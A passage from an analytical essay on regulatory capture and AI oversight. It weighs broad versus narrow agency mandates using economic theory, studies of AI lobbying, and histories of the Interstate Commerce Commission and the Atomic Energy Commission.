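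Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. An agency can do this without splitting in two, by having one team run the checklists and another do the searching. Opponents of broad mandates can reply that the head of the agency still has to divide one budget between the teams, and will face the same temptation to favour the one with measurable results. That is a fair point, but it also applies to narrow bodies, because testing frontier models for even a single danger involves both kinds of work.

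Lee's main objection is that narrow missions leave gaps. Borrowers went unprotected partly because the banking agencies focused on what they saw as their real job. Taking a neglected duty away from an agency helps only if another agency takes it on, and then the two have to coordinate. A body that tested AI models only for cyberattacks and biological weapons might do that well, but another regulator would have to deal with fraud, and the two would need to agree on who handles a model that helps criminals break into bank accounts.

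## The case that other safeguards matter more

A legislature can give an agency an excellent mandate and then cut its budget, deny it the power to demand documents, or let the industry's preferred candidate run it. Some people conclude that a mandate, broad or narrow, is a weak defence against capture. They would rather protect the agency's funding and access to information, make its dealings with industry public, and ensure that an organised group argues against the industry. Some economists add that dividing power over the industry between two or more bodies can help.

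### Money, access and opponents

Barkow's article on insulating agencies is mostly about safeguards of this kind. Bagley's response, *Agency Hygiene* (2010), observed that Barkow moved the debate away from formal independence from the president and towards the conditions in which officials work. One of her safeguards is independent funding. No rewording of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's mandate would have made up for its budget cuts. But if independent funding comes from fees on the industry, the agency gains a reason to keep the industry large.

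A legal right to information would reduce the dependence on companies that critics of broad mandates fear. A regulator that can demand test results doesn't need a company's goodwill to get them. Wei and colleagues suggest reporting and monitoring requirements so that officials can check what companies tell them. Access can't fully replace expertise, though, because officials still have to know what to ask for and how to interpret the answers.

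Barkow also discusses public advocates, officials whose job is to argue for the public in an agency's proceedings. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, analysed a similar check, in which a regulator may side with the industry but a public hearing gives watchdog groups a chance to change its proposal. The paper's conclusions depend partly on how effective those groups are. Defenders of broad mandates hope that rival industries will oppose lax rules out of self-interest. A public advocate can oppose them as part of the job, including those that no other industry has a reason to oppose, such as a lax rule on pool slides.

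### One regulator or two

Separation of regulators means dividing oversight of one industry among several bodies, so that capturing one of them doesn't give the industry full control of its oversight. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that this can protect the public even if none of the regulators is public-spirited.

In their theory, a company knows things about itself that the government doesn't, and profits from the government's ignorance. The government appoints a regulator to find out what the company knows. A regulator who discovers something can report it, or keep quiet in return for a share of the company's profit. The share could be a bribe or a good job later. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to make reporting worth at least as much as silence.

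A simplified example shows why two regulators can be cheaper to keep honest than one. Suppose a developer's new model has two flaws, one in its defences against hackers and one in its safeguards against biological misuse. If the government learns of neither, the company releases the model early and makes $10 million. If it learns of one, the company has to delay and makes $3 million. If it learns of both, the company makes nothing.

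A merged regulator that has found both flaws can offer to hide both. Its silence is worth $10 million to the company, so the government may have to offer to pay the regulator that much to report them.

Now suppose that one body tests for hacking and another for biological misuse. Each has found a flaw in its own area, and neither knows what the other will report. The hacking body's silence is worth $7 million to the company if the biology body also keeps quiet, because it raises profit from $3 million to $10 million, but only $3 million if the biology body reports, because profit then rises from zero to $3 million. If the hacking body demanded $5 million, the company might refuse and expose the official who asked, so the body can safely demand at most $3 million. The same is true of the biology body, so the government can keep both honest for $6 million instead of $10 million.

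*Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000), a survey of this research, explains that when one regulator reports honestly, it becomes harder for the other to strike a deal with the company. Separate regulators don't take this loss to the other into account, but a merged regulator would.

The saving from having two honest regulators instead of one would disappear if hiding each flaw were worth $5 million to the company, whether or not the other was reported. Laffont and Martimort's result also assumes that regulators make only safe offers, which the company would accept in any circumstances. A bolder official who thought the other body equally likely to report or keep quiet could demand $7 million. The company would agree half the time, so the official would get $3.5 million on average, slightly more than the safe offer.

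Other economists have argued that dividing power makes corruption worse, because each official demands a separate bribe and ignores the damage the combined bribes do. Aubert and Laffont think this is misleading because it leaves out the government's response. A government can use the regulators' lack of coordination to buy honest reports more cheaply. But this works only if the government wants honest reports, so separation offers less protection against political capture.

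A bigger weakness, according to Aubert and Laffont, is that the regulators may collude with each other. If they collude perfectly, they are in effect one regulator again. The government can make collusion harder by controlling what each body knows, since officials who are unsure what their counterparts know will find it harder to make a deal. In AI oversight, however, two bodies that kept their findings secret from each other couldn't pool what they had learned about the same model.

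The rules for resolving disagreements between two bodies matter too. Aubert and Laffont use a calculation by the economists Sah and Stiglitz that applies equally well to approving AI models. Suppose each body wrongly approves one dangerous model in ten and wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer needs approval from both, 1% of dangerous models and 81% of safe ones pass. If approval from either is enough, those figures rise to 19% and 99%. Aubert and Laffont favour requiring both approvals where mistakes could threaten society.

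A developer that needs approval from two bodies has to win over both. Ball's competing private regulators would be separate, but a developer could choose among them and would need to win over only one, so they would not give the protection against capture that Laffont and Martimort had in mind.

### Opposed tasks and their costs

Dewatripont and Tirole's 1999 article *Advocates*, as summarised by Aubert and Laffont, gives a reason for dividing tasks that doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt. It considers an investigator whose superiors can see the final decision but not all the evidence behind it, so they can reward the investigator only for the decision. Evidence on one side leads to a change. If there is no evidence, or good evidence on both sides, nothing changes and the investigator earns less.

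Suppose one office looks for reasons both to tighten and to loosen a testing rule, and gets credit whenever the rule changes. Once it finds a good reason to loosen the rule, it has reason to stop looking, because finding a good reason to tighten it could only keep the rule from changing and lose the office its credit. If one office gets credit only for tightening and another only for loosening, each has a reason to keep searching, whatever the other has found. Aubert and Laffont compare this to separating a finance ministry, which looks for reasons not to spend, from the ministries that want the money.

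This is an argument against giving one body conflicting duties, such as promoting an industry and policing it, even if its staff are honest. It doesn't apply to covering many industries, because an office that only looked for dangers could do so just as well in ten industries as in one, if it had enough staff.

The English and Welsh water industry shows how separating regulators' duties can cause problems. After privatisation in 1989, Ofwat controlled prices, while other bodies looked after rivers and the quality of tap water. Their duties were clearly divided, but Ofwat and the environmental regulator often gave companies conflicting signals about what to invest in. Companies had to recover spending on cleaner rivers through prices, which Ofwat controlled. Separation didn't guarantee tough regulation either. According to Aubert and Laffont, water companies made very large profits in the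 first five years, apparently because regulation was too lax.

*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found a related trade-off in theory. Having two regulators instead of one reduced the profit a firm made from its private information, but it also reduced economic efficiency.

Aubert and Laffont recommend that one agency should usually handle an industry's prices, quality and environmental effects, though they allow that the environment may need a separate body. They also favour integrated regulators where experts are scarce, which weighs against splitting up AI oversight. When they compare several regulators with one, they write that "capture and accountability are ambiguous". They say a regulator with many industries might resist interest groups better, but its power might also frighten a government into trying to capture it. This ambiguity gives some support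 to people who distrust the mandate as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that breadth has little effect on capture.

### What the AI evidence adds

Wei and colleagues' interviews were an early attempt to find out how companies influence AI policy in practice. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American civil society groups, and four from European and British ones. None worked for a company that built general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

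After agenda-setting and the other three leading channels, influence over the media and officials' deference to people of high status came up most often, in seven interviews each. The revolving door, personal networks, shared group identity, public relations and influence over private regulators each came up in three to six. Donations and gifts came up in four. Procedural obstruction and flooding officials with information came up in one each.

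Many of these channels work before an agency has made any decision, and sometimes before the agency exists. For example, interviewees worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for later regulation. A mandate can do little about that. None of the experts thought companies were then trying to bring about capture through the structure of regulation, but there was little structure to influence in early 2024, and three leading developers have since reportedly planned their own standards body. The sample was also not random, and the counts measure what experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy.

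Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and earlier access to policymaking for groups outside the industry. Their remedies don't include a broader or narrower mandate. Most interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly. Many also thought little could be done directly about cultural capture.

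Money and expertise are hard to separate because companies already fund some technical posts in government. A former congressional staffer said in an interview that extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could reflect better judgement or industry influence, and it would be easier to tell which if the public paid the experts' salaries.

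*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, used news coverage instead of interviews. In 100 articles about negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, the researchers found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. This suggests that attempts at influence are common, but fitting a pattern requires much less evidence than meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

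Only three of the interviews in Wei and colleagues' study discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) puts more weight on this danger. According to Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit the rules for economic or political advantage. If Metcalf is right, funding and access won't be enough, because even a well-funded agency that could inspect every model might enforce a rule that mainly kept out newcomers. Organised opposition, especially from smaller developers, would help more.

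Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence that outsiders give to US agencies. They collected public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments and mass mailings, they used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have been full of citations.

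Businesses sent more comments than any other group, but cited relatively few sources. Compared with a business comment of the same length, a trade association's comment had about 1.7 times as many citations, a civil society group's 2.3 times and a university's 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

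Many of the 779 commenters cited their own work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture in AI. That counts against the fear that companies will bury AI regulators in technical documents, as Wagner thought they could elsewhere. It is less reassuring about facts that only the companies have. Withholding a bad test result doesn't show up in citations, and a company that can make its case in private meetings has less need to document it in public. The researchers also couldn't tell whether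 the citations influenced officials, partly because many of the proposals haven't led to rules. An AI oversight body would probably benefit more from the right to see unpublished test results than from a better balance of public comments.

### Investigating capture, and the politicians who would have to allow it

Bagley wanted Congress to create a body to investigate regulatory capture. One of his examples is a deadly gas pipeline explosion in California in September 2010, which raised doubts about the federal pipeline safety agency. The industry might have captured the agency, but the agency might also have lacked money, legal authority or competent staff, or the cost of preventing every explosion might have been too high.

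Bagley thought no existing body was well placed to find out. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, usually acts at the request of committees whose members may be part of the problem. Inspectors general, who work inside agencies, can see almost everything but mostly look for fraud, waste and abuse.

The new body would probably sit in the White House, where its reports would be hard to ignore. Its experienced investigators, lawyers and experts on regulation would read emails, trace political donations, ask civil servants whether their bosses had deferred to industry, and look into cases an agency had decided not to bring. At first the body would only report what it found, though Congress could require its committees to hold hearings on the reports. If that didn't work, Bagley suggested considering a stronger version whose proposals would take effect unless Congress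 objected.

Industry might try to capture the investigators as well. Bagley argues that a single interest group would struggle to dominate the body because it would monitor agencies that regulate thousands of companies in very different industries. The body would also have only one task. Even this safeguard against badly designed agencies therefore depends on a well-designed mandate.

Political capture would be harder to prevent. Bagley concedes that a president could block investigations to protect favoured groups, but argues that a hostile president would ignore the reports wherever the body sat. A president could also order the investigators to target agencies that had been too strict with political allies, which would be worse than ignoring the reports.

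Most of these safeguards need the approval of politicians whom the industry lobbies. Bagley doubts that Congress would often reform a captured agency, since few voters would notice and the groups that benefit from the capture would resist. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures, like agencies, are prone to capture by the best-organised groups, which in technology are the large companies. He would mostly leave new technology to the general law on injuries, contracts and fraud, which would avoid creating a new agency for the industry to capture. But courts usually compensate people after they have been hurt, which is a poor way to deal with a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

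The same objection applies to mandates, because the same politicians write them. If Macey is right, a dominant industry can obtain a narrow agency as easily as a weak one. The safeguards may differ more in how long they last. Congress can cut an agency's budget every year, but it usually has to pass a new law to take away a legal right to documents or an independent source of income.

Politicians are also more willing to act after a public failure. Aubert and Laffont found that corruption scandals have usually led countries to change how they organise regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Obama administration split the Minerals Management Service into three agencies without waiting for a new law. It relied on a reorganisation plan that Congress had approved in 1950, and a later administration could use the same authority to merge the agencies again.

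## Adding industries: the Interstate Commerce Commission

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) began in 1887 by regulating only American railroads, and Congress later added pipelines, trucks and ships to its mandate. If covering more industries protects an agency from capture, the railroads' influence should have weakened as the mandate grew. Bernstein, who based his life cycle of regulatory agencies mainly on the ICC, thought the railroads had won it over anyway.

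### Six decades of additions

Congress extended the commission's authority to oil pipelines, express companies and sleeping-car companies in 1906, and to telephones and telegraphs in 1910. The commission paid little attention to the telephone companies, and in 1934 Congress moved communications to the new Federal Communications Commission. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over trucks and buses in 1935, most shipping along the coasts and inland waterways in 1940, and freight forwarders, which combine small shipments into larger ones, in 1942. By then the airlines were the only major carriers outside its authority. Congress abolished the commission in 1995.

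Any claim that the railroads lost their hold on the commission assumes that they once had one, and historians disagree about whether they did in 1887. The political scientist Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, gave the traditional account, in which farmers and merchants demanded protection from high and discriminatory rates and the railroads resisted. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads were instead the most important advocates of federal regulation, because their private agreements to keep prices up kept collapsing and they hoped the government would do better. The 1887 act complicates Kolko's argument because it banned pooling, the practice of sharing out traffic or revenue among competing railroads.

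Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, argued that several interests gained because no single group could dictate the law. A bill needed majorities in both the House and the Senate, the groups' strength differed between the two chambers, and committee members could block proposals they disliked.

The act's rule on short hauls shows how railroads and some of their customers could both benefit. It generally stopped a railroad from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. Suppose a railroad charges $10 a ton from a village that no other line serves, and $8 from a city further up the track where three lines compete. Under the rule, it has to lower the village's price to the city's or raise the city's price to the village's. If a rival then offers the city $6, the railroad can match that only by charging the village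 $6 too. This makes price wars more expensive, which suits the railroads as a group. Shippers in the village no longer pay more than those in the city, but the city's shippers lose out.

In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, the same three economists tested this against railroad share prices. They concluded that the public-interest and private-interest accounts of the commission complement each other. Investors seem to have expected railroads to gain from the act, but the commission's early rulings on short hauls took away some of those gains.

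Votes in Congress are harder to use as evidence. In 1886, between two important House votes on the bill, the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating interstate railroad rates. Poole and Rosenthal, who studied the votes, point out that both the bill and the alternative to it had changed by the second vote, so comparing the two votes can't isolate the ruling's effect.

The historian William Novak argues in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the whole capture story leaves out a long American tradition of public control over business. Reformers of the time already worried about private interests corrupting government and saw independent commissions as part of the answer.

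The commission's early record fits Novak's and Huntington's accounts better than Kolko's, in which the railroads designed the commission to serve them. In 1911, after gaining the power to set maximum rates, it denied the railroads' first request for a general increase. For the next six years it refused such requests or granted only a small part of them, even as the railroads' costs rose.

### Huntington's diagnosis

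Huntington dated the change to the years after the First World War. The commission had ended the worst abuses, so shippers lost interest in it. Farmers had less political weight in a more urban country, and the presidents of the 1920s had little enthusiasm for restraining business. An agency needs allies to protect its budget and powers, and the railroads were available because they had decided it was wiser to accept the commission than to fight it. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, had predicted in the 1890s that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

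The railroads became the ICC's most reliable defenders. In 1950 the president proposed to strengthen the chairmen of several commissions and to appoint them himself. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Attempts to block near-identical plans for two other commissions failed five days later. Huntington attributes the difference to the railroads, although the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, which the railroads were not defending.

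Huntington thought the commission gave the railroads favorable decisions in return for this support. Between 1924 and 1929 it kept freight rates at about 165% of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140%. Wholesale prices fell more than 30% between 1929 and 1932, but "emergency" increases left freight rates slightly higher. The gap closed only with the inflation after 1945, and even then the commission approved ten general increases in about five years. The president of United Air Lines, whose own regulator dealt only with aviation, openly envied how quickly railroads got their increases.

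The commission also shielded railroads from antitrust law. Only one of eleven major antitrust cases that the Justice Department brought against ICC-regulated carriers between 1935 and 1948 relied on information from the commission, and that case was against truckers. In 1932 the main western railroads signed an agreement that set up an elaborate process for settling disputes over rates. Some commissioners knew about it for the eleven years it was in force, but the commission never made the railroads file it. The Justice Department asked for a copy in April 1943 and received it five days later. The railroads filed the agreement with the commission the same day and cancelled it nine days later.

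The most important decisions for the question of breadth concern competition between railroads and the industries that Congress had added. From 1937 to 1940 the commission made truckers prove that a price cut was justified but didn't require the same of railroads. It also generally made truckers charge enough to cover their full costs, including a share of fixed costs, while railroads had to cover only the extra cost of carrying the load. Suppose a load adds $60 to a railroad's costs and $50 to a trucker's, and that including a share of fixed costs, such as the railroad's track and stations, brings the totals to $100 and $75. The railroad could offer $65 but the trucker couldn't go below $75, so the railroad would get the business even though the truck was cheaper by either measure.

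Shipping companies did no better. Between 1930 and April 1935, before the commission had full control over water carriers, railroads filed 136 requests to meet competition from ships by charging less for a long haul than for a shorter one. The commission granted 88, denied 19 and was still considering the rest. After 1940, it regulated most of these shipping companies through a bureau that also handled freight forwarders and rate bureaus. A decade later, that bureau had 21 employees, about 1% of the commission's staff. The number of ships in the coastal trades fell from 378 in 1939 to 136 ten years later. The war was a major cause because it suspended the service, but Huntington blamed the commission for letting railroads keep the traffic afterwards.

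The truckers had tried to protect themselves through the commission's structure. Their main association accepted regulation in 1935 only after assurances that a separate bureau, with no connection to the railroad staff, would enforce it. The Bureau of Motor Carriers got on well with truckers, as one would expect of a department that deals with one industry. But the commissioners above it could reduce its powers whenever they chose. Railroads urged them to organise the commission's work by function instead of by industry, and they gradually took away the bureau's work on rates and accounts.

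Charles Morgan, an economist at the commission, disputed most of this in *The ICC Re-Examined*, a 1953 exchange with Huntington. Morgan argued that freight rates should follow the railroads' costs, not wholesale prices, and that railroads had on average earned less than a fair return. He said that the burden of proof on truckers protected them from ruinous competition with one another. He also listed many defeats for the railroads, including cuts in the value they could claim for their businesses in bankruptcy. Huntington conceded one technical point, that a change in the mix of goods could move the index of freight rates, but he still thought the index was good enough to show the shift after 1920.

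Even the reorganisation of the bureaus can be explained without industry capture. Management consultants working for a Senate committee had criticised the commission for organising some bureaus by function and others by industry, which caused duplication.

Huntington replied that he had only described whom the decisions helped, not whether they were wise. That is fair, but it means his evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Morgan may well be right about some of the general rate increases. He is less convincing about why the commission treated railroads and truckers differently, because protecting truckers from each other doesn't explain why the commission let their largest competitor undercut them.

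### Why the railroads wanted a broader regulator

Morgan and Huntington agreed that the railroads had supported wider powers for the commission. The commission reported in 1932 that there was "substantially no demand" for regulating truckers' charges to protect their customers. Demand for regulation came chiefly from railroads, which wanted minimum prices for trucks, not maximum ones. Railroad representatives helped draft the legislation. The main farm organisations and most industrial shippers opposed it. Most truckers also opposed it at first, though some large long-haul companies were in favour.

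There were also public reasons to regulate. According to a 1978 report by Congress's investigators at the GAO, the ICC had found that anyone could enter trucking, whatever their training or finances, and that many truckers didn't know their own costs. Yet 37 bills to regulate the industry failed before the mid-1930s, and the GAO thought the Depression was what finally led to regulation.

By 1950 the railroads' association had gone further, proposing that the ICC run all federal transport activities, including the agency that built roads. This fits poorly with Macey's conjecture that a dominant interest group will obtain an agency for itself alone. The railroads had something close to such an agency and spent decades trying to broaden it. They assumed that a broader commission would still be theirs, and truckers threatened their profits more by undercutting them than by lobbying against them.

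The industries that Congress added, or threatened to add, mostly wanted narrow regulators. Airlines resisted joining the ICC. By the early 1950s the truckers' association supported splitting it into separate commissions for each kind of transport, with an appeals body to settle disputes between them. Huntington proposed something similar: three commissions inside the Commerce Department, with the secretary setting general policy. C. Dickerman Williams, the department's former general counsel, doubted that the move would end the sympathy for railroads. He pointed to a press report that the commerce secretary supported a bill to speed up railroad rate increases even though the ICC opposed it.

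### How trucking regulation worked

The 1935 act required a new trucking company to get a certificate showing that "public convenience and necessity" called for its service. Companies already in business could get one automatically if they documented their earlier work, but Econlib, an online economics library, describes the commission as quite restrictive about what counted as proof. New companies found it extremely difficult to get a certificate. A certificate could also limit a company to certain goods, customers or places.

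Truckers had to file their prices with the commission 30 days before using them, so competitors could see a planned price cut and object to it. Truckers also set prices together through rate bureaus, which were committees of competing companies. Railroads had similar bureaus, and after the Justice Department began to prosecute them, the ICC lobbied for an exemption from antitrust law. Congress passed one in 1948 over the president's veto. It covered agreements among truckers and shipping companies as well as railroads, provided the commission approved them. Morgan noted that by June 1953 the commission had decided 29 applications, approving six as submitted and 16 with conditions.

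These rules dealt with the usual weaknesses of a cartel, a group of sellers that agrees to keep prices up. High prices attract new sellers, but newcomers needed a certificate. Members are also tempted to undercut each other in secret, but the law made prices public.

The price of certificates suggests that the arrangement was profitable. Kafoglis, an economist at the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, found it paradoxical that truckers were spending millions of dollars a year to buy operating rights from each other when the industry supposedly earned no more than a competitive return. Both can be true because buyers pay for the extra profit in advance. If a certificate brings in an extra $10,000 a year and investors expect a 10% return, a buyer will pay up to $100,000 for it. A buyer who pays that much earns only an ordinary return. The gain goes to whoever received the certificate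 free, and the buyer stands to lose $100,000 if the government opens the market. Kamerschen and Paul (1978) objected in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking* that Kafoglis had not proved his stronger conclusions.

### Measuring who gained

The economist Thomas Gale Moore argued in 1978 that trucking regulation mainly benefited the owners of certificates and the members of the Teamsters, the drivers' union. Deregulation soon made it possible to test his claim.

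If investors think regulation protects a company's profits, its share price should fall when they learn that the protection may end. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, examined how trucking companies' share prices responded to announcements about deregulation. The declines implied a loss of expected profits worth 8% to 19% of the companies' total value. Owners had therefore kept at least some of the gains from regulation. The test covers only companies with traded shares, and it measures what investors expected, which may differ from what happened.

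In *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, Rose (1987) found that union drivers earned about 50% more than non-union drivers before deregulation and less than 30% more afterwards. The drop implied that union workers were losing between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Rose estimated that they had received more than two-thirds of the industry's total gains from regulation.

Later studies qualify the figure for wages. Hirsch (1988) used household survey data from 1973 to 1985 and found that union drivers' pay advantage narrowed mainly in the part of the industry that the ICC had regulated, as expected if regulation was responsible. But a sizeable advantage remained, so regulation was probably not its only cause. *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry* used company records instead and found that deregulation had very little effect on average pay at the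 union companies that survived. Many had not, so drivers may have lost more from the disappearance of union jobs than from pay cuts in those that remained.

These studies show that trucking companies and their drivers gained from rules that railroads had demanded and most truckers had resisted. They don't show whether the railroads gained. By the 1970s the railroads were in serious trouble, and Penn Central, the largest, went bankrupt in 1970. Regulation had done little to stop the long shift of traffic to trucks, and it had become a burden to the railroads too. As early as the 1960s, some railroads complained that minimum rates prevented them from cutting prices to win business back.

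### The commission changes its mind

The ICC then began to loosen its own rules before Congress told it to, which the usual theory of capture does not predict. Moore treats 1978 as the first year of deregulation for trucking and 1979 as the first for railroads, while Congress passed its main laws on both in 1980. Trucking companies and the Teamsters, who had a great deal to lose, fought the change. They were the clients in what Wilson's scheme classes as client politics, but they failed to stop deregulation.

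Breadth does not explain the truckers' defeat well. The commission had regulated both trucks and railroads for more than 40 years without changing course, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated only airlines, also began to open its industry to competition in the late 1970s. Both agencies had new members who favoured competition, and both worked under a president who wanted deregulation at a time of high inflation. Political control can push a regulator towards an industry, but here it moved both agencies away from the industries they regulated. The commission's independence had helped to protect its ties with the railroads, as Huntington complained, and presidential appointments later helped to end its protection of truckers.

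Moore (1982) reported in *Deregulation and Re-Regulation of Transportation* that trucking rates had fallen and railroads were offering new services. A recession had also reduced demand for freight by then, so deregulation may not have been the only cause of the lower rates.

### Failed protection or a wider cartel

Breadth may have failed at the ICC because it came late. The commission had regulated railroads for 48 years before it took on trucks. Its staff knew railroads and its political support came from them, and adding new industries may have changed neither quickly enough. If so, breadth might work better in an agency that starts with several industries of similar strength than in one that adds industries after it has come to depend on one.

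On another reading, the commission's broader mandate made capture worse. A cartel of railroads could not last long once trucks offered the same service for less. Suppose it costs a railroad $6 to carry a load and the commission lets railroads charge $10. A trucker with costs of $7 can offer $8 and take the business. An agency that covers only railroads cannot prevent this, but one that also controls trucking can keep the trucker's price at $10 and refuse certificates to others who would charge less. Railroads and existing truckers then both earn more than they would in open competition, at their customers' expense.

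The two readings predict different losers. If the railroads had kept control of the commission, truckers should have been worse off under it. If the commission was running a wider cartel, existing truckers should have gained along with the railroads, while shippers and people who wanted to start trucking companies should have lost. Huntington's cases from the 1930s and 1940s fit railroad control better, but Rose's findings and the money that truckers paid for certificates fit the cartel better. The commission may well have moved from railroad control to a wider cartel as trucking grew and the railroads declined.

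Even in Huntington's day, truckers complained mostly about how the commission treated them compared with railroads. Truckers in some regions had themselves asked for the minimum rates. Morgan concluded that truckers had made no serious effort to reduce the commission's authority. Their proposal for a separate commission would have kept the regulation under a different regulator.

A dispute over Florida oranges and grapefruit shows how separate regulators can leave room for competition that a merged one can suppress, though one case doesn't prove much. In the 1930s the ICC regulated the railroads that carried the fruit north, while maritime regulators, eventually the Maritime Commission, oversaw coastal ships. The two agencies fought what Huntington called an "administrative duel", each in turn reducing the rates of its own carriers. Each was arguably serving its own industry, but fruit growers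 got cheaper transport. In 1940 Congress gave the ICC control over the ships as well, which made such a contest impossible.

The wider-cartel reading seems to me more useful for judging mandates because it explains why the railroads asked for a broader regulator.

Railroads, trucks and barges sell close substitutes, so a minimum price for one protects the others. An agency that regulated railroads and medicines would have no common price to protect, and drug companies would gain nothing from keeping truckers out of business. The ICC's history is therefore a warning about adding an industry's competitors to its regulator's mandate, but much weaker evidence about adding unrelated industries.

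The same distinction applies to AI. If a regulator designed around the largest developers later began to regulate their smaller rivals too, the largest developers might welcome the change for the same reasons railroads welcomed trucking regulation, especially if the rules required a licence that was hard to get. Banks and hospitals that buy AI models are in a different position, because any restriction on competition among developers would raise their costs.

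The commission did regulate one largely unrelated industry, telephones and telegraphs, from 1910 to 1934. But it gave them so little attention that they could hardly have counterbalanced the railroads, and Congress removed them from its jurisdiction a year before adding trucks.

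## Adding conflicting duties: nuclear power and offshore drilling

Governments sometimes ask a regulator to help an industry grow as well as to keep it safe. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a broad mandate of this kind for nuclear power, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had one for offshore oil and gas. The federal government broke up both agencies after critics blamed their conflicting duties for weak safety regulation, though the critics had a stronger case against the AEC.

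### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors for the first time. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made nuclear weapons, to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. Electricity companies were wary of an expensive and unproven technology, so the AEC offered them free research and waived its charges for nuclear fuel. Strict safety rules would have discouraged them further, and the five commissioners responsible for promoting nuclear power also decided how strict those rules should be.

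Most agencies answer to several congressional committees with different interests. The AEC answered mainly to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nearly all nuclear legislation for both the House and the Senate. Most of its members strongly supported nuclear power, and they criticized the AEC more often for moving too slowly than for being careless.

The committee did sometimes act as a check. In 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough evidence to be confident in the safety of a reactor that a group of companies wanted to build near Detroit. The AEC approved construction anyway and refused to publish the advisers' report. Members of the joint committee objected to the secrecy, and in 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish such reports and to hold public hearings on applications. The companies built the reactor, and part of its fuel melted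 in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

The AEC was also reluctant to publicise how bad an accident could be. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, though they thought such an accident very unlikely. Later that year Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, because companies could not buy enough insurance. Reactors then grew much larger, and when Brookhaven updated its study in 1964 and 1965, the worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when critics demanded it under the Freedom of Information Act.

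The AEC could fairly say that these figures were based on almost every safeguard failing and might mislead people about the real risk. But a pure safety regulator would have had less reason to worry about their effect on public support for nuclear power.

The AEC's reputation suffered most from a dispute over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, backup systems have to flood the core before the fuel overheats. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water did not reach the simulated core as designers had expected. The AEC issued interim standards in June 1971 and in January 1972 began hearings on them, which lasted more than a year. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined the witnesses. Several experts from the AEC's own laboratories admitted doubts about the standards, and some said the agency had discouraged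 them from speaking up. At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened the standards, lowering the maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

The AEC had tried to keep its two duties apart. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran its development programmes, so that the staff reported directly to the commissioners. But the division that developed new reactors kept control of safety research and gave priority to its own projects. The regulators depended on that division for much of what they knew about accidents until the AEC moved safety research to a new division in 1973.

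Congress split the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to the Energy Research and Development Administration. In *Structured to Fail?*, the policy scholar Carrigan links the decision to years of mounting allegations that the AEC's regulation was too weak to prevent a disaster. Supporters of nuclear power also had reasons to want the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, they hoped for an agency that would concentrate on developing energy, and a regulator with no stake in nuclear power might win back some public trust.

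### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. Four years later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found signs that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. It thought the NRC paid too much attention to licensing new plants and too little to the safety of those already running. The split had evidently not changed the staff's habits. The NRC then ordered many expensive changes at existing plants.

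If single-industry regulators are easy to capture, the NRC should be a good example. It regulates few companies, few outsiders understand the technology, and the companies' fees pay for most of its budget. In 1987 a House subcommittee accused it of being too cosy with the industry.

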